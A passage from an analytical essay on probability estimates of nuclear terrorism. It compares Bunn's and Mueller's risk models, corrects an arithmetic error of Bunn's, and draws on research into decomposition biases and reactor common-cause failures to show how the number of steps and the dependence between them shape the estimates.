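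Bunn returned to the inputs in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Guardians at the Gates of Hell* (2007). He assessed what is known about each one and which policies might change it, and set out a way to rank facilities by their security, the threats they face, and the amount and quality of their material. His annual estimate stayed at just over 3 percent. Jeffrey Lewis, who had worked with Zimmerman to estimate the cost of a plot, called the calculation plausible but not definitive in *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007), a post on his blog Arms Control Wonk. Garwin had just told Congress that the risk might be 20 percent a year, and Lewis would have put it at about 2 percent. This is close to Bunn's figure, but Lewis gave no calculation of his own and describes Bunn as a friend, so their agreement adds little support for it.

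### What the policies would achieve

Bunn spends much of the article varying the inputs to see how the total risk changes. If every route is half as likely to succeed, and a group with the material is half as likely to build a working bomb, the chance that an attempt succeeds falls by three quarters, to 1.4 percent. The risk is then 0.8 percent a year and 8 percent over ten years. Reaching 1 percent over ten years, the figure some analysts prefer, would require cutting either the chance of success or the number of attempts by roughly another factor of eight.

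He then considers better security at nuclear sites. No binding global rules exist, so sites tend to be about as secure as their country requires, and a few countries require very little. Most sites may be beyond the reach of any terrorist group. The risk comes mainly from sites whose security a group could plausibly defeat, and governments could remove much of it by upgrading or emptying a small number of buildings. Bunn supposes that upgrades halve the success rate of both kinds of theft. He lowers the success rate of black-market purchases by only 40 percent, because upgrades cannot recover material that has already been stolen. He also supposes that groups make 20 percent fewer attempts once success is less likely. The ten-year risk falls from 29 to 14 percent, and this calculation is correct.

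Bunn's example of better counterterrorism contains a mistake. He supposes that governments eliminate 20 percent of the groups and make the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed, and he reports that the ten-year risk falls to 9.4 percent. He describes this as a threefold reduction from a policy that was "only modestly successful". But he applies the 40 percent reduction to the annual probability, 0.034, when he should have applied it to the probability per attempt, 0.056. The annual probability is already adjusted for the rate of 0.6 attempts a year, and Bunn adjusts for the number of attempts again in the next line.

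With the correct figure, each attempt has a 3.36 percent chance of success. At 0.48 attempts a year, the annual risk is 1.6 percent and the ten-year risk is about 15 percent. The policy therefore cuts the risk roughly in half.

The correction affects the comparison between policies, which is what Bunn wanted the model for. In the published numbers, counterterrorism reduces the risk to 9.4 percent and site security only to 14 percent. In the corrected numbers, the two are almost equally effective, with site security slightly better. Bunn recommended both, so his advice still holds, but a reader who had to choose between them would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the article.

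The site-security example cuts the annual risk by about 56 percent and the counterterrorism example by about 52 percent. These cuts are more reliable than the 29 percent figure in one respect, because neither would change if an attempt to build a bomb were a tenth as likely to succeed as Bunn supposes. That probability multiplies the risk both before and after the policy. However, Bunn also made up the effects of the policies, such as halving the success of thefts, so the similar results are not evidence that the two policies would work equally well in practice.

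The example also allows a rough test of President George W. Bush's claim, influential at the time, that rogue states were "clearly the most likely sources" of such weapons for terrorists. Bunn traces the doctrine of preemptive war, including the case for invading Iraq, partly to that belief. In his example, the state route supplies 0.01 of the 0.20 chance of getting the material. Closing it would therefore remove at most a twentieth of the risk, and less if groups that would have used it tried another route. Someone who shared Bush's view would assign the state route a much higher probability, but would then have to explain why a government would risk giving terrorists the material.

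### Bunn's later estimates

In Senate testimony in 2008, Bunn said that "nobody knows" the probability of an attack. He described his inputs as illustrative and said the true figure could well be higher or lower. But he argued that even if his estimate was wrong by a factor of three to five, the danger would noticeably affect the life expectancy of people who live and work in central Washington or midtown Manhattan, which he thought were the most likely targets.

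His 2015 paper, which the Nautilus Institute published in 2017, replaces the single example with two. Both, he says, are plausible:

| Input | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 2 | 1 |
| Yearly chance of an attempt, per group | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Black market: share; success | 0.5; 0.2 | 0.5; 0.1 |
| Insider theft: share; success | 0.3; 0.2 | 0.3; 0.1 |
| Outsider theft: share; success | 0.15; 0.15 | 0.15; 0.1 |
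| State supply: share; success | 0.05; 0.1 | 0.05; 0.05 |
| Working device, given the material | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Delivery and detonation, given a working device | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Ten-year probability | 27 percent | 0.78 percent |

The shares now fit the evidence better, with half of all attempts made on the black market and very few through states, but the total hardly changes. The pessimistic example comes to 27 percent, or 28 percent with the 2006 formula, because Bunn also lowered the success rate of insider theft from 0.3 to 0.2.

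No input differs between the columns by more than a factor of three, and most differ by about two, yet the annual risk is forty times lower in the optimistic column. About half of that reduction, in multiplicative terms, comes from having a sixth as many attempts, and the rest comes from a lower chance of success at each step. Someone who found every number in the optimistic column slightly more believable than its neighbour would conclude that an attack would probably not occur in the next five hundred years, rather than that it was a serious danger in the coming decade.

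Even in the optimistic example, an attempt has a 0.0078 chance of success, or about one in 128, which is some 8,000 times Mueller's estimate of one in a million. Bunn grants that the risk could be this low, or lower still if terrorists saw such poor odds and turned to other weapons, but he sees "few grounds for confidence" that it is.

A few months after the 2015 paper, Bunn, Malin and colleagues describe the threat without giving a percentage. They say that the probability "may not be" high, and that even a low one should justify an intense effort to prevent an attack. They also offer a formula in which the threat equals intentions times capabilities, minus mitigating actions. The formula can't be used to calculate anything because none of its three terms has a unit, and it is much less informative than the model Bunn had published ten years earlier.

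### Why use such uncertain numbers?

Bunn begins the 2006 article by conceding that nobody can reliably calculate the size of the risk or the best way to reduce it. He thinks the model is useful anyway because it makes people state their assumptions, and he invites readers to put in their own numbers. A critic can say that 30 percent is too high for the yearly chance of an attempt, point to the three to six known cases, and work out how much the answer changes, whereas a critic of Allison's "more likely than not" can only offer a different overall judgment.

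Bunn deliberately kept the model simple. In the 2015 paper he mentions game theory, which would treat terrorists and governments as opponents who respond to each other, but argues that analysts know too little about the inputs to justify the extra assumptions. Policymakers also need to be able to follow the calculation. For similar reasons he did not run a Monte Carlo simulation, which would draw each input at random from a range of values thousands of times and show how widely the results spread. Nobody knows what those ranges should be, so the spread would only reflect more guesses.

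Bunn acknowledges that his model's simplicity is a drawback, but he does not try to measure its effect. He writes that model uncertainty, or doubt about whether the calculation has the right structure, is typically far greater than uncertainty about the values of the inputs. His two 2015 examples share one structure, with the same four routes and the same few steps, and both treat all groups and attempts as independent of one another. The range from 0.78 to 27 percent therefore reflects only his doubts about the inputs. Downes and Hobbs go further and argue that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk" to which nobody can meaningfully attach a number.

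Bunn argues that the case for action does not need an accurate estimate. Even if the risk of nuclear terrorism were 1 percent over ten years, the expected cost would be $40 billion, or $4 billion a year. He told the Senate that nobody in their right mind would run a nuclear power plant upwind of a major city if it had a 1 percent chance of blowing up within ten years.

This argument, like Allison's, fails if Mueller is right. Bunn's 2006 example has six attempts per decade. Their expected cost would be about $24 million if each had a one-in-a-million chance of success, and about $7,000 if the chance were one in 3.5 billion.

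## How the number of steps changes the answer

Bunn uses three probabilities between the start of an attempt and a detonation, while Mueller uses twenty. An attempt has a 5.6 percent chance of success in Bunn's 2006 example and about a one-in-a-million chance in the higher of Mueller's two estimates. Neither man converted his figures into the other's terms, but doing so suggests that much of the gap comes from the number of steps.

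### Each model in the other's terms

A group facing twenty equally hard barriers needs about an 87 percent chance of passing each one to have a 5.6 percent chance overall. Spreading overall odds of one in 3.5 billion evenly over Bunn's three steps gives odds of about one in 1,500 at each step, and spreading odds of one in a million gives about one in 100.

Both estimates look more extreme after the conversion. One in three seems a moderate estimate of the chance that hired smugglers will stay loyal, but one in 1,500 is a drastic estimate of the chance that a group with a working bomb will manage to set it off. Likewise, a 40 percent chance of building a device seems cautious, but an 87 percent chance at every barrier means that the insiders, smugglers, scientists and neighbours each let the plot go on about seven times out of eight.

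Each man's typical probability can also be applied to the other's list of steps. Mueller's one in two, applied to Bunn's three steps, gives 12.5 percent per attempt, more than twice Bunn's own figure. Mueller's one in three gives 3.7 percent. Bunn's three probabilities are equivalent to 38 percent at each step, and 38 percent at each of Mueller's twenty barriers would give odds of about one in 220 million. Bunn is therefore about as pessimistic as Mueller about each step, and their estimates differ because Bunn has seventeen fewer steps.

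Mueller's barriers can be sorted into Bunn's three steps. Barriers 1 to 5 cover finding a poorly guarded store and getting the uranium out through insiders. Barriers 6 to 15 cover building the bomb, including moving the stolen uranium to the workshop, which Bunn also counts as part of turning the material into a weapon. Barriers 16 to 20 cover taking the finished bomb to its target and setting it off.

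| Stage | Mueller's barriers | At 1 in 2 each | At 1 in 3 each | Bunn's figure | Bunn's figure spread over the same barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the material | 1–5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 243 | 0.2 | 72 percent each |
| Building a device | 6–15 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 59,049 | 0.4 | 91 percent each |
| Delivering and detonating it | 16–20 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 243 | 0.7 | 93 percent each |

If each of Mueller's barriers has a one-in-two chance of being overcome, Bunn's probability of success is about 6 times Mueller's for getting the material, 410 times for building the bomb and 22 times for delivering it. The first ratio uses Bunn's average for all four routes to the material. Barriers 1 to 5 describe a theft with inside help, to which Bunn gives a 0.3 chance of success, and using that number raises the ratio to about 10. The largest difference is over building, which accounts for more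 than half of the total gap on a logarithmic scale.

The gap between Bunn and Mueller is much larger for building than for delivery because Mueller divided building into ten barriers and delivery into five. The last column of the table shows that Bunn's estimates give terrorists nearly the same chance of overcoming each barrier in both stages. If Mueller had divided building into five barriers and kept the chance at one in two for each, the gap there would be about thirteenfold, and delivery would be the stage on which they disagreed most.

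### Splitting a step

Suppose an analyst gives a group a 50 percent chance of keeping its workshop secret. The analyst then splits secrecy into three conditions: nobody on the team talks, the police don't find the workshop, and the neighbours don't get suspicious. Mueller lists these as separate barriers. Describing secrecy in more detail doesn't make it harder to keep, so the three conditional probabilities should still multiply to 0.5. If they are equal, each must be about 79 percent.

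When a step is split into parts that must all happen, each part must be at least as likely as the whole step, because the step can't happen without it. The more parts there are, the closer to 100 percent their probabilities have to be to keep the overall estimate the same. Suppose an analyst gives a plot a 50 percent chance of staying secret, then splits secrecy into three parts. If the analyst assigns 50 percent to each part, the estimated chance of secrecy falls from one in two to one in eight with no new information about terrorists.

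Mueller himself says that his fifth barrier, which requires the insiders to hand over the uranium and the uranium to be real and of usable quality, could count as three barriers, raising the total from twenty to twenty-two. At one in three each, the odds of success would fall from one in 3.5 billion to one in 31 billion. To keep his original answer, each of the three new barriers would need a 69 percent chance of being overcome instead of 33 percent.

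| Number of steps | Result at 1 in 2 each | Result at 1 in 3 each | Chance needed at each step for a 5.6 percent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 27 | 38 percent |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 59,049 | 75 percent |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3.5 billion | 87 percent |
| 22 | 1 in 4.2 million | 1 in 31 billion | 88 percent |

A default number is most misleading when it stands for ignorance. Writing 50 percent for "I don't know" does limited harm in a single answer, such as one to Lugar's survey, but multiplying twenty such answers together makes the plot look almost certain to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, later included this kind of mistake in what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

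Splitting steps can also lower the estimate from Bunn's model. Someone could split the building step into moving the material and making the device, and the delivery step into deciding to use the bomb and managing to do so. If each half got the probability that Bunn gave the whole step, the chance of success per attempt would fall from 5.6 to 1.6 percent, and the ten-year risk from 29 to 9 percent.

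None of this proves that Mueller's answer is too low. He may have thought about each barrier separately and concluded that a group would fail at least half the time at a typical one. In that case the parts don't have to match an earlier estimate for a larger step, and the long product is correct unless success at different barriers shares a cause, such as the group's competence. But he gives the fifth barrier, which he regards as three in one, the same chance of success as barriers that contain only one difficulty. If he had chosen each number to fit its barrier, the fifth would have been lower or the others higher.

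### Judging a long chain all at once

Mueller can reply that judging a complicated plot as a whole is worse, because people who do so overestimate its probability. Psychologists have good evidence for this. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between bets, which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. In one bet, a player won by drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. In another, the player had to draw a red marble seven times in a row, putting it back each time, from a bag in which 90 percent were red. Most people preferred the seven draws, although they succeed only 48 percent of the time.

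People made the opposite mistake when one success was enough to win. A bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10 percent red marbles has a 52 percent chance of winning, but most people preferred the 50 percent bet on a single draw. Tversky and Kahneman attribute both results to anchoring, in which people start from the chance of success on a single draw, 90 or 10 percent, and don't adjust far enough for the number of draws. They argue that anchoring also makes people too confident that plans with many stages will succeed.

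A terrorist plot to build and use a nuclear bomb has many steps, and someone who hears it described one plausible step at a time will tend to judge the whole plot about as plausible as its parts. Mueller makes a similar complaint about people who call each barrier difficult but "not impossible". This tendency is also a reason to doubt estimates that experts made for the whole plot at once, such as Allison's. It applies to a lesser degree to Bunn's estimate, because his 0.4 probability for building the bomb is a single judgment covering ten of Mueller's barriers.

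But the marble bets show the direction of the error better than its size. A person who prefers a 48 percent gamble to a 50 percent one may have overrated it by as little as two or three percentage points. The error could be much larger in a longer chain, since twenty draws at 90 percent all succeed only 12 percent of the time and few people would guess so low. Nothing in the experiment suggests an error of 59,000 times, the size needed to bring Bunn's figure down to Mueller's more generous one. Bar-Hillel's subjects also knew what was in the bags, so they could have improved on intuition by multiplying, but nobody knows the probability that a terrorist group could bribe a guard.

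### Naming the ways to fail

Making a list changes people's judgments too. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. Its branches included a weak battery, a defective fuel system and "all other problems". They asked one group of experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cars that would not start and divide them among the branches. Other mechanics got a version with three major branches missing. The failures from those branches should have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half as much as it should have.

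Students missed even more than the mechanics did. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still didn't fully correct for the missing branches. So a nuclear specialist reading Mueller's twenty barriers may still give too little thought to routes to a bomb that are not on the list.

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how finely they divided the tree. Adding detail had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made people attribute more of the failures to it. If this carries over to Mueller's list, his fifth barrier would look more formidable as three barriers than as one barrier that describes three difficulties, even with almost the same wording.

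*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) gives a general account of such results. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, which the paper calls unpacking, usually raises the judged probability. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58 percent. Others judged the components separately and gave 22 percent for heart attack, 18 percent for cancer and 33 percent for other natural causes, a total of 73 percent.

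The theory also predicts that unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely. In Mueller's calculation, the event is a detonation and the alternative is that the plot fails somewhere. He unpacks failure into twenty parts and leaves success as a single outcome, so his readers will probably find success less likely than if he had just asked whether a group could do it. Bunn does the reverse at the first stage, where he lists four ways to get the material, so each author's layout pushes readers toward his own conclusion.

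Whether unpacking makes a judgment better or worse depends on what people would otherwise have overlooked. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) found both effects among doctors. In the study, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average. The others saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, averaged 31 percent on the shorter list and 16 percent on the longer one. The longer list probably reminded some doctors of diseases they had not considered, much as Mueller's list might remind an alarmed reader that a plot needs smugglers who don't talk.

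Redelmeier and colleagues ran another experiment in which forgetting could not explain the result. They described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to judge the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14 percent for dying in hospital, 26 percent for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living longer than ten. Exactly one of these has to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but the averages add up to 164 percent. Every group overestimated the probability of its outcome compared with published medical data. People who judge the ways a plot could fail one at a time may likewise overestimate the probability of each, which would make their estimate of the plot's success too low.

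Asking about success instead of failure would probably not remove the effect. Redelmeier and colleagues asked half of a group of medical students to judge a patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay, and the other half to judge the same patient's chance of dying there. The averages were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99. The inflation therefore came from comparing one specific outcome with several that nobody had spelled out, and not just from exaggerating whatever people had to judge.

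The researchers recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. For nuclear terrorism, this would mean listing what could go right for the group alongside what could go wrong, such as a guard who leaves a door open or a theft that nobody notices. Tversky and Koehler also found that the inflation was smaller when people judged frequencies. It may therefore be safer to ask "How many of 1,000 groups with the material would build a bomb?" than "How likely is it that a group with the material would build one?"

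### When breaking up a judgment helps

Even an unbiased person gives somewhat different answers to the same question on different days. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) examines when breaking a probability into parts reduces this random error. It derives a formula for the error in the combined estimate from the characteristics of the component judgments, and compares that error with the error from judging the probability directly. The benefit depends on how good the component judgments are.

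Splitting an estimate into parts can reduce its error. Suppose a group with the material has an even chance of recruiting a weapons scientist. An analyst estimates the chance of a working device with the scientist and without, then averages the two. If each estimate is typically off by ten percentage points and the errors are independent, the average is typically off by about seven, because the errors partly cancel.

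*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) tested this approach on graduate business students, using 32 general knowledge questions. For each question, some answers came from direct judgments and others from combining conditional probabilities based on a related event. The researchers gave the questionnaire more than once to measure consistency, and scored the answers for accuracy. The combined answers were more consistent and more accurate than the direct ones.

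Multiplying a long chain of probabilities magnifies errors more than averaging them does. If an analyst is typically off by a factor of 1.2 at each of twenty barriers, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 2.3, which is small in a dispute where estimates differ by factors of tens of thousands. But if every number is too low by a factor of 1.2, the product is too low by a factor of 38. A group whose true chance at each barrier was 60 percent instead of 50 would have overall odds of one in 27,000 instead of one in a million. With three steps, the same error in each would change the answer by a factor of only 1.7.

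Reliability also doesn't prevent this kind of error. An analyst who assigns a probability of one in two to every barrier on a given list will get the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, tested multiplication more directly in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). They asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States in a year. Some guessed the total, while others estimated parts that the researchers then multiplied. For six very large quantities, multiplying usually made the estimates much more accurate. Direct guesses about car accidents were typically off by a factor of 93, and estimates built from parts by a factor of less than two.

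For four smaller quantities, multiplying estimates of the parts mostly made the answers worse. People who directly guessed the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States were off by a factor of about five, while those who estimated the parts were off by a factor of 47. The parts were no easier to judge than the total, and their errors were not independent. One part was the population of the United States, which can be looked up, but the typical participant got it wrong by a factor of two.

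MacGregor and Armstrong think multiplication helps with extreme quantities because people have no feel for them and guess more ordinary numbers. As an example from their own field, they cite an earlier paper, co-written by Armstrong, that misprinted 66.5 million as 66.5 billion. Later writers repeated the figure without noticing. They also expected people to guess too high for tiny numbers, such as one in ten million. If so, direct estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism would be too high when the true probability is extremely small, as Mueller believes it is.

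Their experiment doesn't settle whether he is right, since none of the ten quantities was a probability. Their advice to multiply only when the answer is both uncertain and extreme is also hard to apply here, because an analyst would have to know roughly how large the chance per attempt is before choosing the method. If it is one in a million, it is extreme and a long chain of steps should improve the estimate, but if it is 5.6 percent, it is not extreme and a long chain could easily make the estimate worse.

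The other condition, that the parts should be easier to judge than the whole, is more useful. It supports splitting a step when there is separate evidence about the parts, and leaving it whole when there is not. Almost all the expert testimony on building a bomb, from Taylor's confidence to Wirz and Egger's doubts, is about the whole task. Nobody has data on how often neighbours report a secret bomb workshop to the police. Mueller could have adopted Wirz and Egger's view and put the whole building stage at one in a thousand, which is almost exactly the result of multiplying his ten barriers at one in two each. His critics would then have had to argue about whether terrorists can build a bomb, a question physicists can help answer.

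## What happens when the steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities of passing twenty barriers is valid if each probability is conditional on success at every earlier step. But those conditional probabilities usually change along the way. A group that has passed ten barriers is probably richer, more skilled or more disciplined than one that has passed none, but Mueller gives both the same one in three chance at the next barrier. Using one number throughout in effect assumes that the steps are independent, because a group's earlier success then has no effect on its chances at the next step.

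### What does "one in three" refer to?

Mueller's figure could be a conditional probability, meaning that a group that has overcome every earlier barrier has a one in three chance of overcoming the next. Multiplying the figures then gives the correct result, however strongly the steps depend on one another. The figure could instead be an average, the chance that a typical group would overcome that barrier if it got there. In that case, multiplying is correct only if the barriers are independent.

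Mueller's wording favours the conditional reading. One barrier is moving the uranium across unfamiliar country while being pursued, which only a group that has already stolen it would face. But the uniform odds fit this reading badly, because they imply that a group which has robbed a nuclear site, crossed a border and kept a team of scientists quiet for a year has no better prospects at the next barrier than a new group had at the first. This could be true if the later barriers were just enough harder to offset the group's proven ability, but he doesn't argue that they are.

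He seems to have allowed for what happens earlier in the plot, such as the pursuit, but not for what success at the early barriers would show about the group. Competence, for example, is a common cause, a factor that raises or lowers the chance of success at many steps together. Leaving out a common cause can greatly change the estimated risk.

### One competent group in ten

Suppose that one group in ten is very competent and has a 0.8 chance of passing each barrier, while the rest have a 0.28 chance. For any one group, the barriers are independent. The average chance of passing a barrier is 0.332, so an analyst considering the barriers one at a time could reasonably settle on Mueller's one in three. Raising 0.332 to the twentieth power, for twenty barriers, gives a chance of one in 3.8 billion.

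The true odds are far better for the terrorists. Of a million such groups, 100,000 are competent, and 80,000 of those pass the first barrier along with 252,000 of the others. After all twenty barriers, about 1,150 competent groups remain and almost certainly none of the others. The probability that a group picked at random will succeed is

0.1 × 0.8^20 + 0.9 × 0.28^20,

or about one in 870. This is four million times Mueller's figure, although the average chance at each barrier is almost the same as his.

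The weaker groups drop out early, so the groups that reach the later barriers are nearly all competent:

| Barrier | Share of groups reaching it that are competent | Chance that a group reaching it will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 percent | 33 percent |
| 2nd | 24 percent | 41 percent |
| 3rd | 48 percent | 53 percent |
| 4th | 72 percent | 66 percent |
| 5th | 88 percent | 74 percent |
| 6th | 95 percent | 78 percent |
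| 11th | almost 100 percent | 80 percent |

The last column contains the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires. Multiplying all twenty gives one in 870, which is correct. Mueller's one in three is right for the first barrier in this example but much too low from the third onward.

The result depends heavily on the invented figure of 0.8. If the competent groups had a 0.7 chance at each barrier, the overall odds of success would be about one in 12,500, and at 0.5 they would be about one in ten million. The share of groups that are competent matters less. Even if only one group in a million had a 0.8 chance at each barrier, the odds would be one in 87 million, still 40 times higher than Mueller's.

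The same arithmetic applies to a single group whose ability is unknown. An analyst who thinks there is a 10 percent chance a certain group is very competent, and a 90 percent chance it isn't, should also arrive at one in 870. So Mueller can't avoid the problem by considering only one group, such as al-Qaeda, unless he is sure how competent it is.

He could answer that his one-in-three probability already describes the most capable group anyone should expect, in which case the example would be irrelevant and his product would stand. That position is coherent, but it is a claim about the most capable terrorists in the world, and his evidence is mostly about how hard the task is for anyone.

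He could also object that competence is not a single quality. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda were better at staying hidden than at nuclear work. Suppose that ten of the barriers require technical skill and the other ten require secrecy, and that one group in ten is good at each, with no correlation between the two. The odds fall to about one in 8,700. This weakens the effect of the common cause by a factor of ten, but the odds are still 400,000 times higher than Mueller's.

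Like competence, a group's location and state support can affect several steps at once. Downes and Hobbs criticize event trees for treating all terrorist groups as generic, and they contrast Aum with al-Qaeda. Aum was based mainly in Japan, a rich country with working police and intelligence services. Al-Qaeda operated across several countries, some of which had no effective security forces, and at times it had direct support from a state. A group with a government's protection would find it easier to set up a workshop, keep it running and avoid the police, even if its members had no special talent.

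### The widest possible range

If an analyst knows only that the average chance at each of twenty barriers is one in three, the chance of passing all twenty could be anything from zero to one in three. It can't be higher, because a group that passes every barrier must pass the first. It would equal one in three if the same third of groups passed every barrier and the rest failed at all of them. It would be zero if every group were certain to fail at some barrier, for example because those able to steal the uranium could never build the bomb. The chance would equal Mueller's one in 3.5 billion only if the steps were independent, or by an unlikely coincidence.

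With twenty barriers, average success rates alone would guarantee some chance of overall success only if each were above 95 percent. Otherwise, the failures could be spread among the groups so that every group failed at one or more barriers.

A short chain has less room for this kind of error. If Bunn's 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 were averages instead of conditional probabilities, the chance of passing all three steps would be at most 0.2, the smallest of the three. That is less than four times his product of 0.056. The same correction could multiply Mueller's figure by more than a billion. Bunn also states his last two probabilities conditionally, so the chain rule applies to them directly.

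### When success makes the next step harder

Dependence between steps can also lower the terrorists' chances, because a noticed theft sets off a manhunt. Suppose that guards notice half of all successful thefts and raise the alarm, which makes six later barriers harder to pass. A group has a 0.8 chance of passing each barrier if nobody noticed the theft and a 0.3 chance if somebody did. It passes all six 26 percent of the time without an alarm and less than 0.1 percent of the time with one. Its overall chance is 13 percent, half what it would be if thefts were never noticed.

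Averaging these figures before multiplying would make the group's chances look much worse than they are. The average chance at each of the six barriers is 0.55, and multiplying six of those together gives under 3 percent instead of 13. The alarm harms the group, but it is also a common cause that determines whether all six barriers are hard or all six are easy. Mueller avoids this mistake by assuming that somebody would soon notice the theft, which would make all the later barriers hard. Allison's evidence against that assumption therefore matters a great deal.

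In other cases, groups that are better at one step are worse at another. A large team is more likely to build a working bomb, but it has more members who might talk. Suppose half of all groups use a large team, with a 0.9 chance of building the bomb and a 0.2 chance of keeping the secret, and the other half use a small team, with the chances reversed. The average chance is 0.55 for each task, and multiplying the averages gives 0.30. But every group's chance of doing both is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, so assuming independence overstates the danger.

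Most of Mueller's barriers can be sorted by what they have in common:

| Shared factor | Barriers | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and money | Finding a badly guarded store, equipping a workshop, recruiting scientists, adapting the blueprints, making a device that works | Success at one suggests success at the others |
| Discipline | Keeping insiders, scientists and the second team loyal, preventing leaks, not alarming the neighbours | Success at one suggests success at the others, but every new recruit adds a risk |
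| Whether anyone has noticed the theft | Escaping pursuit, using smugglers who could claim a reward, hiding the workshop from police, crossing borders with the bomb | A noticed theft makes all of them harder, and an unnoticed one makes all of them easier |

Two of the three factors favour a group that has already completed some of the steps, and the third depends on how often thefts go unnoticed. On balance, assuming independence probably makes Mueller's estimate too low if his numbers are averages, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

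### What reactor engineers learned

Engineers faced the same problem in nuclear reactors, which rely on backups. If one pump fails, another should start, so a serious accident usually requires several devices to fail together, just as a terrorist plot succeeds only if every defence against it fails. According to *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981), an engineer named Epler wrote the first article on the subject. His simple calculations suggested that failures with a shared cause could be as much as 100,000 times more important than coincidental ones.

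WASH-1400, the reactor study that used event trees, tried to allow for this. Its method appears in a volume of appendices, the NRC's *Failure Data* (1975). In one example, each of two pumps has a one in 1,000 chance of failing to start. Both fail one time in a million if the failures are independent, but one time in 1,000 if a single defect always disables both. The study used these figures as its lower and upper limits. The upper limit follows from the rule above that a combination of events can't be more likely than its least likely member.

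When the gap between the limits mattered and the analysts had no better information, they took the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the two limits. For example, they gave each of two sets of amplifiers a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly calibrated. The same people might make the same mistake on both, so it was unclear how far the failures were linked. The chance that both sets were wrong was between one in a million, if the failures were independent, and one in 1,000, if they always happened together. The geometric midpoint is about one in 32,000.

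Applying this method to Mueller's barriers would raise the probability from one in 3.5 billion to about one in 100,000, or from one in a million to about one in 1,400. Neither figure deserves much trust. Samanta and Mitra report that the Lewis review of WASH-1400 called the use of the midpoint arbitrary. They add that an absurdly low lower limit lowers the estimate too. The product of twenty barriers is an extreme example of such a limit. The lower limit is also wrong for terrorism, because it rules out success at one step making another harder.

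The NRC appendix also describes a more careful method, which is to list the possible common causes, multiply the probability of each by the probability that everything fails if it occurs, and add the results. The example of competent and less competent groups uses the same formula, with a group's ability as the cause. A rare cause can make up most of the total if it makes everything much more likely to fail together, which is how one group in ten can account for nearly all successful plots.

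Other engineers used the beta-factor method, which an analyst named Fleming developed at Gulf General Atomics. Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its backups. If each of two pumps fails one time in 1,000 and beta is 0.1, a shared cause disables both one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often as both would fail if their failures were independent. Adding a third or fourth pump of the same kind barely helps, because the shared cause disables those too. Fleming and a colleague estimated beta for six types of component and found values mostly between 0.1 and 0.2.

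Using such a value for terrorism would greatly increase the estimated risk. Suppose each of Mueller's twenty barriers fails to stop a group one time in three, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables all the barriers. One plot in thirty would then succeed. Even with a beta of one in a million, the probability of success would be one in three million, more than a thousand times higher than Mueller's estimate.

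But Fleming's values come from sets of similar components, and a border guard has very little in common with a suspicious neighbour. Engineers make shared failures less likely by using different types of equipment, physically separating the backups and having a second person check the work. The defences against a nuclear plot already have much of this variety. No single event would disable them all, so a beta of 0.1 is surely far too high. The barriers do all face the same group, though, and studies of pumps can't measure how much groups differ.

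The closest parallel in reactors is human error. In one case that Samanta and Mitra discuss, an operator tests three pumps one after another and might leave the valves closed on all three. The mistakes are linked because the same person follows the same procedure each time. A mistake on the first pump makes a mistake on the third more likely, but not the reverse. Samanta and Mitra doubted that the beta-factor method could handle such errors. The steps of a plot also happen in order, so an informer recruited at the start threatens every later step, while one recruited in the last week threatens only the delivery.

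Engineers eventually collected data to replace these rough methods. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes a database of shared failures that the NRC and the Idaho National Laboratory maintain for American reactors. Analysts use it to estimate how often a failure affects one component, two, three or more. The records go back to 1980, but updates since 2009 have left out everything before 1997 because shared failures had become much less frequent, so old data can mislead even for pumps and valves.

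Engineers now have the opposite difficulty, a shortage of recent failures. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (2026) warns that if analysts divide the recent records into finer categories, their starting assumptions will dominate the results. Analysts of nuclear terrorism have no such records. They can ask, as engineers do, what could make several defences fail together, but they have to guess the numbers.

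### Michael Levi's layered defence

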